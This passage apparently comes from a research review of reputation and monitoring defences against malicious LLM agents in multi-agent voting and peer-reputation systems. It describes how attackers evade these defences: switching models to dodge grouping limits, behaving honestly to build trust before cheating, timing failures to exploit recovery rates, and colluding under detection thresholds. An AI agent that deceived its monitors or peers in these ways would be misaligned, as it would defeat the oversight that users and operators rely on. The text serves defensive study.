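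Equal voting failed when well under 50% of agents were adversarial, because a wrong answer can win without a majority. Three matching wrong answers can beat seven honest ones if no three honest agents agree.

MiniRep had a clear lead only in mathematics. Its accuracy there fell by 4.8 points under attack, compared with 0.9 for the best alternative, so it led because it started with higher accuracy. With only weaker models, MiniRep scored 35.7%, slightly below the best alternative's 36.0%.

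Its success also doesn't depend on identifying the attackers. The combined detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers in mathematics, along with 9% to 10% of the others, and roughly 10% of malicious answers in programming. The model that judged correctness was more useful. It rated about 98% of malicious mathematics answers as low quality, but also about 45% of the other answers, many of which may have been wrong.

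The alternatives that track agents' records learned from the same correctness judgements, but only after each vote. MiniRep also used them before the vote, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reputation from the benefit of checking answers before voting. The researchers also left out the debate in which such agents normally revise their answers.

The limit on agents that share a model requires an accurate list of which agent uses which model. Attackers can avoid the limit by using different models. In one test, the three attackers ran on three different models, so the limit did not treat them as a group. In an evolving population where every agent uses the same model, the limit could not separate honest agents from attackers.

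The attackers adapted only to a limited extent. In one attack, the researchers used MiniRep's current records to decide which malicious agents should act. They did not test attackers who had full access to the models that screen the answers and could use it to search for wrong answers that pass. They also tested only a 30% share, so the results don't show at what share MiniRep would fail.

### Can a defence work against a majority?

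RAPS, the system in which each agent privately monitors its peers, kept its accuracy even when most agents were malicious. Li and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and told the attackers to give misleading reasoning.

| Honest and malicious agents | Adversarial share | Accuracy with reputation | Accuracy without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
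| 5 and 0 | 0% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 and 1 | 20% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 and 2 | 40% | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 86.3% | 53.6% |
| 2 and 3 | 60% | 83.0% | 33.3% |

This is consistent with the 50% limit for majority votes, because RAPS does more than count votes. Each agent's monitor is a language model that judges whether a peer's message is sound. The same model got 81.7% of the questions right on its own, so the monitors could probably recognise many bad arguments. With three attackers and two honest agents, RAPS did about as well as that single model, which suggests the defence mainly helped honest agents ignore the attackers.

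The number of honest agents may also matter. Accuracy was higher with five honest and five malicious agents than with three honest and two malicious ones, despite the larger adversarial share. These results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform on tasks that the monitors can't judge. The attackers also followed a fixed instruction instead of learning what the monitors accepted.

### Attackers that wait

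An attacker can behave well until its record gives it enough weight to do damage. Beta reputation, one of the rating rules in the MiniRep experiments, scores an agent as (1 + successes)/(2 + successes + failures). An agent with 30 successes and no failures scores 0.97, and its score falls to 0.5 only after 30 failures.

A rule that gives recent results more weight reacts faster. Another method in the comparison moves an agent's score 15% of the way towards its latest result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with a near-perfect score falls below 0.5 after five failures, but it can climb back above 0.9 with 11 successes. It could therefore cheat on nearly a third of its tasks by repeating this cycle.

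MiniRep lowers an agent's short-term record faster than it restores it. The record moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. Two failures would bring it below 0.5, and returning to 0.9 would take 20 successes. An attacker who repeated this cycle could cheat on about 9% of tasks if this record were the only safeguard, though MiniRep also keeps long-term records. An honest agent that made two mistakes would face the same slow recovery.

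In the experiments, attackers behaved honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked on the remaining 70. With a mix of strong and weak models on the programming tasks, the attacks reduced accuracy under equal voting from 83% to between 45% and 48%, depending on which agents were malicious. MiniRep scored 81% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the repeated cycles described above, in which attackers return to honest behaviour to rebuild their records.

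In an evolving population, a lineage could also behave exactly like honest agents until it holds a majority, so nobody could identify its members from their records before then. The lineage would have no fitness advantage during that time, but it could still take over by chance. In a finite population without new mutations, a type that leaves as many copies on average as the others eventually takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, so a hidden lineage that starts at 5% has a 5% chance.

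### Signals that are hard to fake together

A designer can arrange incentives so that manipulators end up worse off, rather than trying to keep the adversarial share below a threshold. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes scoring each account by the lowest of several signals, chosen so that faking one tends to damage another.

Suppose an account scores 40 for recognition and 60 for the trustworthiness of the accounts that endorse it. Each fake endorsement raises recognition by 3 points and lowers trustworthiness by 1. If the account's overall score is the average of the two signals, every fake endorsement adds 1 point. If the overall score is the lower of the two, five fake endorsements raise it from 40 to 55, where both signals are equal, and further ones reduce it. Under this second rule, an account that started with 60 on both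 signals would gain nothing from fake endorsements.

Prost proves a general version of this result. If no combination of attacks raises every signal by more than it costs, the net gain from manipulation can't exceed the gap between the account's highest and lowest honest signals. If such a combination exists, the gain grows with the size of the attack. The proof assumes that an attack's effects and costs are proportional to its size, and that all signals are on the same scale.

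Scoring agents by their lowest signal instead of the average can make faking harder to evolve. With an average, a mutation that fakes one signal usually raises fitness, so a population can evolve to fake the signals one at a time. With the minimum, an agent whose signals are all equal gains nothing until it can raise all of them. But an agent whose lowest signal is easy to fake still benefits from faking that one alone.

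Prost designed a reputation system called MagMell around this idea but has not implemented it and has tested only parts of it, on synthetic data. MagMell ranks authors mainly by how often others recognise their work, and lowers the rank of accounts with suspicious patterns. In one simulation, 400 endorsements from fake identities lowered a newcomer's rank by 62 percentile points. When Prost averaged the signals instead, the same attack raised it by 42 points. Small attacks could still help an account, since adding five machine-generated papers raised its rank by 1 to 3 points before accounting for the attacker's costs.

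This protection also harms honest users. An honest author's rank correlated less closely with the quality of their work under the minimum (0.51) than under the average (0.62). The screens for suspicious behaviour lowered the rank of 7% of honest accounts, typically by about 37 points. In a more varied population, the system sent 9.5% of honest authors with unusual habits to a human examiner, compared with 3.5% of other honest authors. 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher if they had started again under a new identity.

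Some of MagMell's screens also withstand only a small share of colluders, because they flag accounts in the most extreme 2% of the population and a larger group can make its behaviour look normal. In a simulation where colluders made up 5% of the population, without screens they ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality, and with these screens they ranked 34 points above them. Adding a fixed limit on how often authors return one another's endorsements put the colluders 27 points below honest authors. However, the simulated colluders always returned endorsements and did not try to stay just under the limit. The limit would also flag about 6% of honest authors who have only five endorsements.

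A geometric mean, which multiplies the signals, may be a better way to combine them than taking the minimum. It ranked honest accounts more accurately and also made every tested attack lose rank. Prost leaves the choice open until someone tests both rules against attackers that optimise a mix of strategies.

MagMell also relies on trusted accounts as starting points for measuring trust. It uses five separate sets of them and takes the median result, so an attacker has to control at least three sets to push the result outside the range of the honest sets' results. If an attacker had an independent 30% chance of capturing each set, it would capture at least three 16% of the time, the same risk as for a random panel of five.
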